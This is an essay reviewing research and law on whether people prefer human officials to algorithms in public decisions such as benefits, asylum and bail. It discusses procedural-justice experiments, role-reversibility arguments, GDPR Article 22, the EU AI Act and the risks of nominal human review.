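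Verfassungsblog's *Thoughts on the Black Box* (2022) makes a similar case from administrative law. An official who refuses a benefit must state the legal basis so that the applicant can challenge it, but nobody asks how her brain weighed the evidence. The article proposes holding automated systems to the same standard. A system and an official would each draft a decision on the same case, and a senior official would finalise the more convincing draft without knowing who or what wrote it. The proposal is meant for routine written decisions, and the article acknowledges that this approach could entrench the vague explanations agencies give now.

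One reply is that giving reasons affects what people do next. An official who says she refused a claim for lack of medical evidence commits herself to treating similar claims the same way, and colleagues can criticise her if she doesn't. In a follow-up to the photograph experiment, people tended to stick with the face they had defended, even though they had not chosen it. By contrast, explanations of a complex system's decisions often come from a second, simpler model and have no effect on what the system decides next. The difference is real, but one official's commitment does not bind the official in the next office, as the disagreement among asylum judges shows.

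Scale is a better reason to demand more evidence about a system than about an official, since one hidden flaw can affect every claim the system decides. It also makes sense to demand more because the evidence is easier to get. An agency can test a system on thousands of invented files, changing one fact at a time, but no official could work through that many.

These arguments support stricter testing before an agency adopts a system, but they don't show that officials are more accurate. Neither does the fact that people find officials easier to understand. The greater accuracy of algorithms also can't be assumed. Emma Young, who writes for the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, points out that the complaint about double standards holds only if algorithms are more accurate, and in bail decisions that depends on the algorithm.

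### Evidence that people do not always judge algorithms more harshly

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from other people in various estimation and forecasting tasks. Protte and Mir Djawadi conclude from the wider research that people's attitudes depend on the context. Signs of expertise make people more willing to follow an algorithm, while experts in a field are often more averse to algorithms than non-experts.

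Part of the difference may be that advice leaves the person in charge. A claimant cannot ignore a refusal the way someone estimating a number can ignore a bad suggestion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, similarly found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. In a hybrid public decision, though, the official makes any change, not the claimant.

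Discrimination is another exception. Bigman and colleagues found in 2022 that people felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated against women in hiring than when a person did, largely because they were less likely to see prejudice behind the algorithm's decision. This seems to conflict with Mok and colleagues' loan experiment, in which ratings of the model fell more than ratings of the analyst after an error that disadvantaged women. But Mok and colleagues asked about the predictions, not about outrage. Outrage is partly a reaction to motives, so people can think an algorithm's decision is unfair without being angry at it.

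The main experiments on aversion used statistical models or an unspecified "algorithm", so they may be a poor guide to how people react to language models. A language model can give reasons in ordinary sentences, so people might feel they understand it, just as they think they understand a judge. They may also expect more from it, since Dietvorst suggests that people could think a system that learns is more likely to give a near-perfect answer than a fixed formula with the same record. Either reaction could weaken the preference for a human even if the system were no more accurate.

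### What correct information should change

If people prefer officials because they misjudge accuracy, telling them the true error rates should weaken the preference wherever the algorithm is more accurate. Showing them how differently two officials decide the same file should lower their opinion of officials. Asking them to explain step by step how an official reaches a decision should make the official seem harder to understand, as it did with judges.

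How people learn about a forecaster's accuracy affects whether they choose it. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, accurate feedback made people less likely to choose the better forecaster, because they saw its mistakes one after another. Showing people both forecasters' error rates side by side might have the opposite effect, and some experiments have presented accuracy this way.

If the preference persisted after such a comparison, that would be evidence against the idea that false beliefs cause it, but some versions of this view could still be true. A person might accept that a system makes fewer mistakes and still react more strongly to each mistake it makes. Or she might know that an official's average error is larger and still choose the official for the chance of an exactly right answer. Chicago Booth reports that participants in Dietvorst and Bharti's research did something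 similar, choosing their own predictions even when they recognised that the algorithm performed better on average.

### When preferring a human is not a mistake

Participants in the business school experiment earned bonuses only for accuracy, so choosing the less accurate forecaster cost them money. Public decisions can involve other aims. A claimant who prefers an official to an algorithm has not necessarily misjudged their accuracy. She may know that the official is more likely to get her award wrong and still want someone to listen to her, or someone who must answer for the result.

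She would be mistaken if the official did not provide those things, or if she underestimated how much accuracy she was giving up. Her choice is also harder to defend when the agency makes it for everyone, because the extra errors then affect other claimants, some of whom would have preferred the system.

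## The view that a human treats people more fairly as individuals

A claimant may care about how the agency treats her as well as what it decides. Psychologists have studied this concern since the 1970s under the name "procedural justice". Their central finding is that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the process was fair. On this view, people prefer a human official because they expect a person to hear them out, consider what is unusual in their case and treat them with respect.

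The research began with the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, who compared two kinds of trial in the laboratory. In an adversarial trial, each side presents its own evidence and arguments, whereas in an inquisitorial trial, the court leads the inquiry. Participants thought adversarial trials gave fairer results, whichever side won. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, explains that this was mainly because the parties had more control over what the court heard, which researchers call "voice".

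The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler broadened the theory. In Tyler's account, people look for four things:

- Voice is the chance to present their side of the case.
- Trust is the sense that the authority means well and is trying to be fair.
- Standing is polite and dignified treatment as a full member of society.
- Neutrality is even-handed, consistent treatment based on facts.

People who lose are still less satisfied than people who win. But if they think the process was fair, they tend not to hold the loss against the judge or the law.

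Only some of these criteria favour a human. Noisy officials fail on consistency, although a person who sees only her own case cannot tell. In the RAND survey, most people with an opinion thought AI was less biased than humans. Peluso Lopes is more doubtful, because an opaque system's biases are hard to detect. The official's advantage seems clearer on the other three criteria, since a computer has no goodwill towards anyone.

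### Two reasons for wanting a voice

Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted a voice because it gave them some influence over the result. Lind and Tyler added that an authority that lets people speak shows that it regards them as members of the community. The two accounts make different predictions when someone speaks too late to change the result. She gains no influence, but the authority may still show her respect by listening.

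In 1990, Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested why people want a voice in decisions by giving 179 students a task with a work goal. Some students could express their views before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke. The students' sense of control explained only part of this effect, so people seem to want a voice both to influence decisions and because they value being heard.

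A work goal in a laboratory matters far less than a disability benefit. People also value a chance to speak only if they feel heard and do not see their participation as a sham, according to evidence reviewed in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022). In one study the paper cites, speaking up with little prospect of influence made people rate a procedure as less fair.

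Suppose the woman claiming a disability benefit mainly wants influence. An automated system that takes in her account of her illness, and changes its decision when it should, gives her that, while an official who has already made up his mind does not. If she wants recognition, it matters more who is listening. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that legal procedure respects people by treating them as people with their own view of how a rule applies to them. It is not obvious that a computer can do this, though perhaps the agency can through the procedure it designs.

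### The fear of becoming a number

*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports four laboratory experiments with 798 participants and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. People thought a personnel decision was less fair when an algorithm made it than when a human made the same decision.

People see algorithms as less fair because of what Newman and colleagues call "reductionism". They believe that an algorithm turns a person's qualities into numbers and loses so much information that it judges her without the proper context. As an example of resistance, Newman and colleagues describe engineers at Google who rejected a proposal to use algorithms for hiring and promotion, even though managers had shown that the algorithms were more efficient and just as accurate.

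The wish for individual treatment is partly a belief about accuracy. According to Newman and colleagues, people think the algorithm is unfair because they assume it relies on incomplete information. If so, people should object less to an algorithm that they believe considers the whole person. Accuracy and respect are also hard to separate. An employee who misses a promotion after a review that ignored relevant facts will probably feel disrespected as well as misjudged.

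In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found a similar worry in medicine. Patients resisted AI because they thought it would neglect what was unique about them, and those who saw themselves as more unusual resisted it more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers presented the care as personalised, or when the care was for someone else. In most experiments on public decisions, participants consider a stranger's case, so the results may understate how much people want individual consideration for themselves.

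People may also want a decision-maker who can set a principle aside. In *People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms* (2022), Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz report experiments with real money at stake, in which participants preferred a human with discretion to an algorithm that strictly applied fairness principles written by humans. From a second experiment, the researchers concluded that participants valued the human's freedom to depart from the principles, rather than human involvement in itself. That would give people little reason to prefer a benefits official to a computer if the official had to apply the rules just as rigidly.

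### Dignity and consistency

An official who can respond to one person's circumstances can also treat two similar people differently. In *Noise*, Kahneman and his co-authors accept that people want a real person who will listen and has the power to put things right, and that such contact inevitably produces noise.

American death penalty cases show how serious the conflict between consistency and individual treatment can be. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences, saying they treated convicted people as a "faceless, undifferentiated mass". Mandatory sentences are consistent, but they leave no room for a defendant's history or the circumstances of the crime. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Court considered a study of Georgia, where juries had discretion. In that study, after allowing for other differences between cases, the odds of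 a death sentence were 4.3 times as high for defendants accused of killing white people as for those accused of killing Black people. The Court upheld McCleskey's sentence, but acknowledged that the power to be lenient is also the power to discriminate.

Noisy discretion can still be better than a consistent rule. Suppose 100 people a year miss a benefits deadline for a good reason, such as a stay in hospital. A system that strictly enforces the deadline refuses all 100. If officials have discretion, half of these people might reach a sympathetic official who accepts 90 per cent of good excuses, and half a strict one who accepts 30 per cent. The officials then help

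50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.3 = 60

of the 100. A claimant's chances depend heavily on who opens her file, but the officials wrongly refuse 40 people instead of 100. (They may also accept some bad excuses, which the rigid rule would not.)

The agency could also improve the rule by adding exceptions. If these covered 80 of the 100 good excuses, a system could accept those 80 and wrongly refuse only 20 people. Kahneman and colleagues reply similarly to the objection about dignity, arguing that a crude rule's faults are no reason to give up on reducing noise. Losing a benefit because of which official happened to open the file is also undignified.

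This reply is convincing for excuses the agency can foresee. The other 20 people have circumstances that nobody thought to write into the rule, so they need a decision-maker who can depart from it. This is another reason to send unusual cases to an official.

### A hearing before a machine judge

If people prefer a human because they expect a hearing and individual consideration, giving an algorithmic system those features should make it more acceptable. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested this with two vignette experiments in the United States. Participants read about a man who lost his case before either a human or an algorithm. In the first experiment, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The second used only the bail case.

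The researchers also varied whether John had a hearing. In the algorithm's version, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and participants read that the algorithm could use the hearing to assess his credibility and emotions. The researchers also varied whether people could understand how the decision-maker reached the decision. In the understandable version, the decision-maker used a flowchart that let anyone work out how much each factor mattered, but John received no individual reason for losing.

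The table shows how each change affected ratings of procedural fairness, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Change | First experiment (1,710 people) | Second experiment (5,086 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm in place of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing added | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Decision made understandable | +0.31 | +0.30 |

All of these effects were statistically significant. The standard errors in the second experiment imply that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8, so using an algorithm lowered ratings by about a third of a standard deviation.

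In the second experiment, participants rated an algorithm that provided a hearing and an understandable decision no less fair than a human who provided neither. The two features together roughly made up for the algorithm's lower fairness rating, an effect Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". This could matter in practice, because many human decisions involve no hearing and a hearing before a machine might be cheap to provide. But a human judge with both features still scored higher than an algorithm with both, so the experiment does not show that the features remove the preference for a human.

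A hearing may also raise an algorithm's rating less than a human's. In the first experiment, it raised the human's rating by 0.47 points and the algorithm's by 0.13. In the second, the gains were 0.36 and 0.23. The difference between the gains was not significant in either experiment, and Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a real difference. However, the precision-weighted average of the two differences is 0.17 points with a standard error of 0.09, which is on the edge of significance, so the question is still open.

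The researchers then looked at which beliefs might explain the algorithm's lower rating. They attributed 29 per cent of the gap to beliefs about accuracy, 27 per cent to beliefs about whether the decision-maker had considered all the relevant facts, 12 per cent to whether it had understood John's perspective and only 2 per cent to whether John felt he had a good chance to speak. They conclude that "hard" factors such as accuracy matter more than distinctively human ones. The analysis relies on an assumption the researchers could not verify, that no unmeasured difference between participants affected both these beliefs and their fairness ratings.

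Voice may still matter despite the 2 per cent figure. In the experiment, John got a hearing equally often before the human and the algorithm, so the chance to speak could hardly explain a gap between them. In a real agency, automation may remove that chance. Considering all the relevant facts is close to what Newman and colleagues mean by individual treatment, so part of the "hard" explanation supports the view that people want individual consideration.

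If people especially want a human for moral judgments, the gap should be larger for a prison sentence than for a camera refund. The gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. This order fits that prediction, but the differences were not significant, and the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

### Letters that explain the decision

In their German experiment, Henning and Langenbach varied the reasons in official letters. Each participant read three cases, in which an Afghan asylum seeker asked to move closer to his sister, a mother applied for a place in a bilingual daycare centre, and a graduate applied for a master's degree in psychology. The letter had either an official's signature or a statement that the decision was fully automated. The researchers averaged two ratings, one for the fairness of the decision and one for how appropriately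 the authorities had treated the applicant.

The table uses the daycare case to illustrate the five kinds of letter. The figures cover all three cases together. They are in points on a seven-point scale and are adjusted for participants' backgrounds.

| Reason in the letter | Daycare example | Gain for human decisions | Gain for automated decisions | Human's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
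| None | Refusal only | – | – | 0.58 |
| Empty | The decision follows the applicable regulations | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | Places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| What could have changed the result | Choosing centres further away could have led to an offer | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| Cause of the result | The chosen centres have no free places | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |

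Giving reasons specific to the applicant's case raised the ratings of both human and automated decisions, but it raised the automated ratings more, reducing the lead of human decisions by about two-thirds. An automated decision with an individual reason scored at least half a point higher than a human decision with no reason.

In the university case, individual reasons reduced the gap to less than 0.1 points. In the asylum seeker's case, the gap was about 0.2 points and no longer significant, although a difference of that size may be real. In the daycare case, the human still had a significant lead of 0.26 or 0.36 points, depending on the kind of reason, compared with 0.63 when the letter gave none.

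German law allows agencies to leave reasons out of some automated decisions. Judging by these results, giving reasons would do the most to make decisions seem fair in those same cases.

Individual reasons may have worked partly by persuading people that the result was right. A mother who learns that every place is taken can see that an official would have refused her too. The combined rating does not distinguish this effect from a feeling that the agency treated her properly. All three cases also had fairly clear grounds for the decision. A short, truthful reason is harder to give when a decision depends on many factors or requires discretion, and some complex systems cannot provide an explanation of what caused their results.

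### Is the human a sign of fair treatment or its source?

People may see a human's involvement as a sign that somebody has considered the case individually. Someone who reads a refusal letter containing only the decision and an official's signature may assume that the official thought about the applicant's circumstances. If the letter explains how the rule applies to those circumstances, the reader no longer has to infer this from the signature. This would explain why individual reasons narrowed the gap in Henning and Langenbach's experiment, while an empty reason did not.

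If people value human involvement mainly as a sign of fair treatment, an agency could provide much of what they want without having an official decide each case. An automated system might give the claimant a clearer explanation and a more accurate decision than an overworked official would.

The hearing experiments fit this idea less well, because adding a hearing did not narrow the gap between human and machine. This may be because people can read an individual reason but have to trust that a machine has listened, though neither team tested this explanation. People may also have still favored the human because they doubted the machine's accuracy, wanted human recognition or wanted someone who must answer for the decision.

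### When nobody has listened

However, an agency can stage a hearing or make up a reason without anyone having listened. Chen and colleagues themselves warn about long hearings that never change the result and "faux explanations" that calm people but are untrue.

Fairness ratings might not reveal the deception. In the German experiment, the empty statement that a decision followed the regulations raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points. For human decisions in the university case, it raised them about as much as individual reasons did. People also tend to apply social rules to computers even when they know the rules do not apply. For example, they rate a computer more kindly when that same computer asks for the rating. A claimant could therefore feel heard by a chatbot that replied sympathetically, even if nothing she told it reached the system that decided her claim.

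Officials can pretend to listen too. An official can nod through a hearing after making up her mind, or paste a standard paragraph into every refusal. With either an official or a system, the claimant had real influence only if saying something different and relevant could have changed the decision. An agency can test this in a system by running the same file with and without the claimant's testimony. It cannot run the same test on an official because she cannot forget the testimony she has heard.

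Such tests can show that a system responds to what people tell it, but not that it understands them. The legal theorist Lon Fuller held that adjudication is distinctive because the people affected take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments, and that whatever destroys the meaning of that participation destroys the integrity of adjudication. Someone who agrees with him could say that a system may change its answer in response to a new argument without being persuaded by it.

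How much this matters depends on the decision. A claimant who sends in a missing payslip mainly needs the agency to take it into account, and the agency can show her respect by making sure its system does. This seems less adequate for an asylum seeker describing torture, who may reasonably want another person to understand what happened to her. That is a reason to provide an official who has time to listen and the power to act on what she says, rather than one who signs letters without reading them.

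## The view that a person must answer for the decision

People may want a human involved in a public decision because someone then has to answer for it. On this view, whoever uses public power needs the authority to use it, must be able to give reasons, and should face blame or dismissal for using it badly. A computer system cannot regret a mistake or lose its job over one. If an official signs refusal letters without reading them, claimants get no hearing, but they at least know whom to blame.

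The evidence that people prefer human involvement because they want someone to answer for the decision is mostly indirect. This explanation fits the finding that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, because they see no one with a bad motive. Crootof and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which people thought legal decisions were less legitimate the more AI contributed to them, although the source of the data mattered far more. Neither result shows that people were looking for someone to hold responsible. The moral and legal arguments for having a person answer for decisions are much better developed.

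### Who has the right to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that using power well or for acceptable ends does not give anyone the right to hold it. South Africa's apartheid government was right to enforce the law against murder, but doing so did not make it legitimate.

Automation can bring in new decision-makers, which raises the question of authority again. When American courts adopted the risk-assessment tool COMPAS, its maker, Northpointe, gained an influence over defendants' liberty that had previously belonged to the state. Stone and Mittelstadt think such a change needs its own justification, even if the court was already legitimate, and they consider three possible sources of that justification.

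Consent is a poor justification for automating public decisions. Someone claiming a disability benefit may not know that an automated system is involved, and they cannot take their claim to another agency. People with little money have the fewest alternatives, so their consent would be the least voluntary.

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. This standard can support basic rights, but it cannot settle how many harmless defendants a court should jail to prevent one crime. Reasonable people disagree about that, and someone has to choose a number before a risk-assessment tool can recommend anything.

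Democratic authorisation handles disagreement better because it gives citizens equal influence over who holds power and on what terms. Citizens do not have to settle the technical details. For example, a parliament authorises insurers to sell policies and limits what they may do, but does not set each customer's premium. It could authorise an automated system in the same way. Real democracies do not give citizens fully equal influence, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

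This account does not require a person to decide each claim. A fully automated benefits system could meet its conditions if a clear statute authorised it, voters could remove the legislators responsible, and claimants could appeal. An agency that bought a tool without any legal basis would not meet them, even if an official reviewed every case.

### Judges who could themselves face judgment

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer an argument that does require a human in the individual case. They do not rely on humans being more accurate. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

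1. Citizens of a democracy are equals.
2. Judging gives one person power over another.
3. This power is compatible with equality only if the judge is also open to judgment, so that the two could in principle change places.
4. A machine cannot stand trial or go to prison.
5. A machine therefore cannot judge people as their equal, however accurate it is.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call the condition in the third step "role-reversibility", and their main example is the criminal jury. Jurors are ordinary citizens who could one day be defendants, so they can look at the accused and imagine being in their place. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson add, half-jokingly, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. They do not claim that juries arose because of role-reversibility, but they think it is among the best reasons to keep them.

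Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in a sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, that role-reversibility makes mercy possible. They consider mercy essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. A programmer could tell a system to reduce certain sentences, but they would presumably consider that a lenient rule, not an act of mercy.

The role-reversibility argument fits some public decisions much better than others. Anyone can become disabled, so an official who decides disability claims might one day have to file one. But an American citizen who works as an immigration judge will never need asylum in the United States. The argument therefore gives weak support to human judges in asylum cases, where a person's need for a sympathetic hearing may be greatest. Role-reversibility also doesn't reduce noise, because two jurors or officials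 who are equally liable to be judged themselves may still disagree about the same case.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. For example, living under the law they apply may discourage judges from being cruel or self-interested. If that is why role-reversibility matters, testing and public control might serve the same purpose for AI judges. But if being judged by an equal is valuable in itself, nothing else can replace it. Measuring a system's performance could not settle which of these is true.

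### Huq's case against a general right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq makes the most detailed case against a general right of this kind. He first asks what the right would mean. Since people already shape every automated system, the right adds something only if it requires a person to exercise judgment after the system has assessed the individual. Unless its supporters can explain why judgment at that point matters, he argues, the right is little more than "an aesthetic preference".

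Huq considers decisions that governments make in large numbers and for which they have plenty of past data, such as those on welfare and bail. He examines four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning, and effects on society as a whole. He concludes that none supports a general right.

Huq points out that American constitutional law requires procedures that keep the overall risk of error acceptably low, not a correct decision for each person. If a machine makes fewer errors than officials do, accuracy is a reason to use it. He takes seriously the worry that the machine's errors may fall mainly on one race or sex, but returning to officials who make more errors can leave the same inequality in place.

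Huq considers people's wish to take part in a decision even when they cannot change the result, and looks at whether the law already protects this interest in similar situations. If the law does not, and nobody seriously objects, he thinks the interest is probably too weak to support a new right. He distrusts general appeals to dignity, noting that a 2011 survey found that Supreme Court justices used the word in five different senses.

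He proposes instead a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his proposal more broadly as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. It also suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI.

Huq's argument about participation is his weakest, because people can fail to object to a practice that treats them badly. He acknowledges that existing law is only a rough guide to what matters morally, and that he has no complete answer to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who ties the law's moral claim on citizens to their role as responsible participants. Huq does not find that idea compelling, but someone who does can reject his conclusion without being wrong about how well machines perform.

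A right to a good system may also do little for a person the system misjudges. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official found the mistake. Even if a court had found that the system worked well overall, Taylor would still have had nowhere to live.

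Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose a remedy closer to her problem. They want individuals to have a right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to rules for the system as a whole. Huq's case against putting a human in every decision does not rule out such a right.

### Where the two sides part

Huq argues that individuals have no general right to a human decision, while Stone and Mittelstadt argue that good performance does not give anyone the right to decide. These positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because a legislature could satisfy both by authorising an accurate system and giving people a way to contest its results.

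Huq's main disagreement is with Brennan-Marquez and Henderson. He looks for an interest that a human decision would protect but a good machine could not, while they think the relationship between the judge and the person judged matters apart from any such interest. But they focus on criminal trials, and Huq's analysis leaves out many of the questions that trials now settle, so their arguments conflict mainly over bail and sentencing. Neither argument gives a strong reason to require an official to check whether a claimant's payslips add up.

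A public decision can be legitimate and still have bad results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. People took over the decisions and found far fewer. Residents were entitled to influence how their city made such decisions, but their influence did not make the choice a good one.

### What the law requires

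Many governments have endorsed some version of the right. A 2026 paper, *The right to human decision*, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among them. Many of these endorsements appear in ethics guidelines, which a claimant usually cannot enforce in court. Shany (2023) compares the case for the right with past justifications for new human rights in international law. The comparison can help predict whether the right will gain full legal recognition, but it does not establish that people ought to have it.

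Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A government can therefore legislate for full automation. Germany allows it for administrative decisions that involve no discretion or margin of judgment, provided a legal rule permits it. When a decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

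Article 22 reflects a concern about dignity. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, describes a fear that the data held about a person (her "data shadow") will count for more than the person herself.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to use nominal human review to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan. A lender then turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a person could be left without an explanation, because the agency would not have made the decision and the lender could not explain the score. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office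 that nearly always follows its system's recommendation, though the court did not say how much reliance counts as drawing strongly.

The required quality of the human's review is also unclear. Huq notes that the GDPR does not settle whether a reviewer must reconsider the whole decision or only check that proper procedure was followed. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* finds no guidance on how to judge the quality of an after-the-fact review.

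Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The stated purpose of this oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the human's role is mainly to prevent harm.

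High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, but the duties do not yet apply to them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. At the end of 2026, someone who objects to an automated benefit decision in the EU must therefore rely on the GDPR and national law.

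**The United Kingdom.** The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosens the British version of Article 22. It generally permits significant decisions without human involvement if the organisation informs the people affected and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, and would normally cover a disability claim. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so having a person approve it without real review should not be enough to avoid the rules. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

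Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts systems into four levels according to their likely effects. A system may decide alone at the two lower levels, where the effects are brief or likely to be reversible, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse. This reserves officials' time for decisions that could do lasting damage.

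The United States has no general federal right to a human decision. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *State v. Loomis* that a risk score may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely remain in the community. A judge must therefore decide, but the ruling does not ensure that the judge will give the score little weight. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are among the states building stronger rules for public agencies, including lists of the systems in use, impact assessments and human review.

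### Nine roles for a human in the loop

These laws put people into automated decisions for different reasons and seldom specify which one applies. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles a human might play. In the table, the Michigan, French, fighter-pilot and licensing examples come from their article, and the others are illustrations.

| Role | What the human is there to do | Public-sector example |
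|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or results that do not suit the case | After a lawsuit, Michigan agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Staff process claims by hand during a breakdown |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | French administrative law requires an explanation of the algorithm's recommendation |
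| Dignitary | Treat the person with respect and not as an object | An officer listens to an asylum seeker in person |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | A judge answers for a bail decision after seeing a risk score |
| Stand-in | Show that the agency has done something about the risks | An official initials each decision because a policy requires a human |
| Friction | Slow the process down | An official must approve each deduction from a claimant's wages |
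| "Warm body" | Keep a human in a job | Fighter pilots resist the idea that drones could replace them |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | A clerk at a vehicle licensing office enters a driver's details |

One person can fill several roles. An official who phones a claimant about a missing payslip may correct an error, explain the decision and show respect in the same call. The roles can also conflict. An official who spends an hour on each case provides friction and perhaps dignity, but keeps other claimants waiting.

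The distinction between these roles matters to the puzzle because a human who fails at one may succeed at another. Green's evidence that reviewers often fail to correct algorithms is a strong reason to doubt the corrective role, but it has little bearing on whether an asylum seeker benefits from telling her story to a person. An agency needs to know which role a reviewer is meant to fill before it can judge whether she fills it. It can test whether she corrects errors by comparing error rates with and without her, but to learn whether she provides accountability, it has to check whether anyone has ever faced consequences for a bad decision.

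Accountability is harder to separate from correction than the table suggests. Crootof and colleagues say that a human can fairly bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A reviewer needs much the same things to catch a mistake. A judge who hears the evidence and is free to reject a risk score can answer for her decisions, even if she makes slightly more errors than the algorithm would. But a clerk who cannot see the system's inputs or change its output can fairly answer only for pressing the button. Accountability can therefore justify accepting a less accurate human, but not a reviewer in name only.

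### The moral crumple zone

Laws that put a human in the loop can also make the wrong person answer for a decision. The researcher M.C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest human in an automated system can take the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or installed it. According to Crootof and colleagues, American judges regularly hold the human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots.

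Ten sailors died in a 2017 collision involving the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*. The ship's new navigation system was error-prone, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realising it. A notice showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed the mistake. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. By the end of 2019, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology had faced any known consequences.

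The captain may have deserved some of the blame, since he had far more authority than a benefits clerk and chose the manual mode, but punishing him did not fix the screen.

Benefits offices can create a similar problem without an accident. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan to use an AI tool for rulings on unemployment benefits. The tool processes hearing transcripts and evidence, then produces a recommended ruling with an analysis. A human referee signs the ruling if she agrees. The state hopes to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

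In an eight-hour day, a referee could finish two rulings at the old speed and 96 at the new one, which allows five minutes for each file. If the tool were wrong 6 per cent of the time, about six of the 96 recommendations would be wrong, and her signature would make her responsible for any she missed. Much of the time saved may come from drafting, which would leave her more time to think than these figures suggest. But if she disagrees with a recommendation, she has to revise the document, and the department investigates the discrepancy. The investigation could help the agency find faults in the tool, but referees could also learn from it that signing is easier.

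The referee would also be giving reasons she did not write. Crootof and colleagues warn that unless the human understands the basis of a recommendation, her explanation is little more than a rationalisation after the fact. A claimant could not tell from the ruling whether the referee had that understanding.

Working with an AI system may gradually make a reviewer worse at her job. Spatola reports that people in his research who received direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time, and then became less able to spot even obvious errors. He calls review under these conditions "procedural theater". If an agency chose the tool, the workload and the targets that led to this reliance, it seems unfair to put all the blame on the reviewer.

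### Making the agency or the minister answer

One reply is that someone more senior can answer for the system, without a reviewer in each case. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) defend a version of this reply in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They agree that responsibility must rest with humans, not with the system itself. Accountability works on people partly because they fear losing status, money or freedom and cannot simply switch those fears off, whereas a programmer can change how a system responds to penalties or delete its memory of them.

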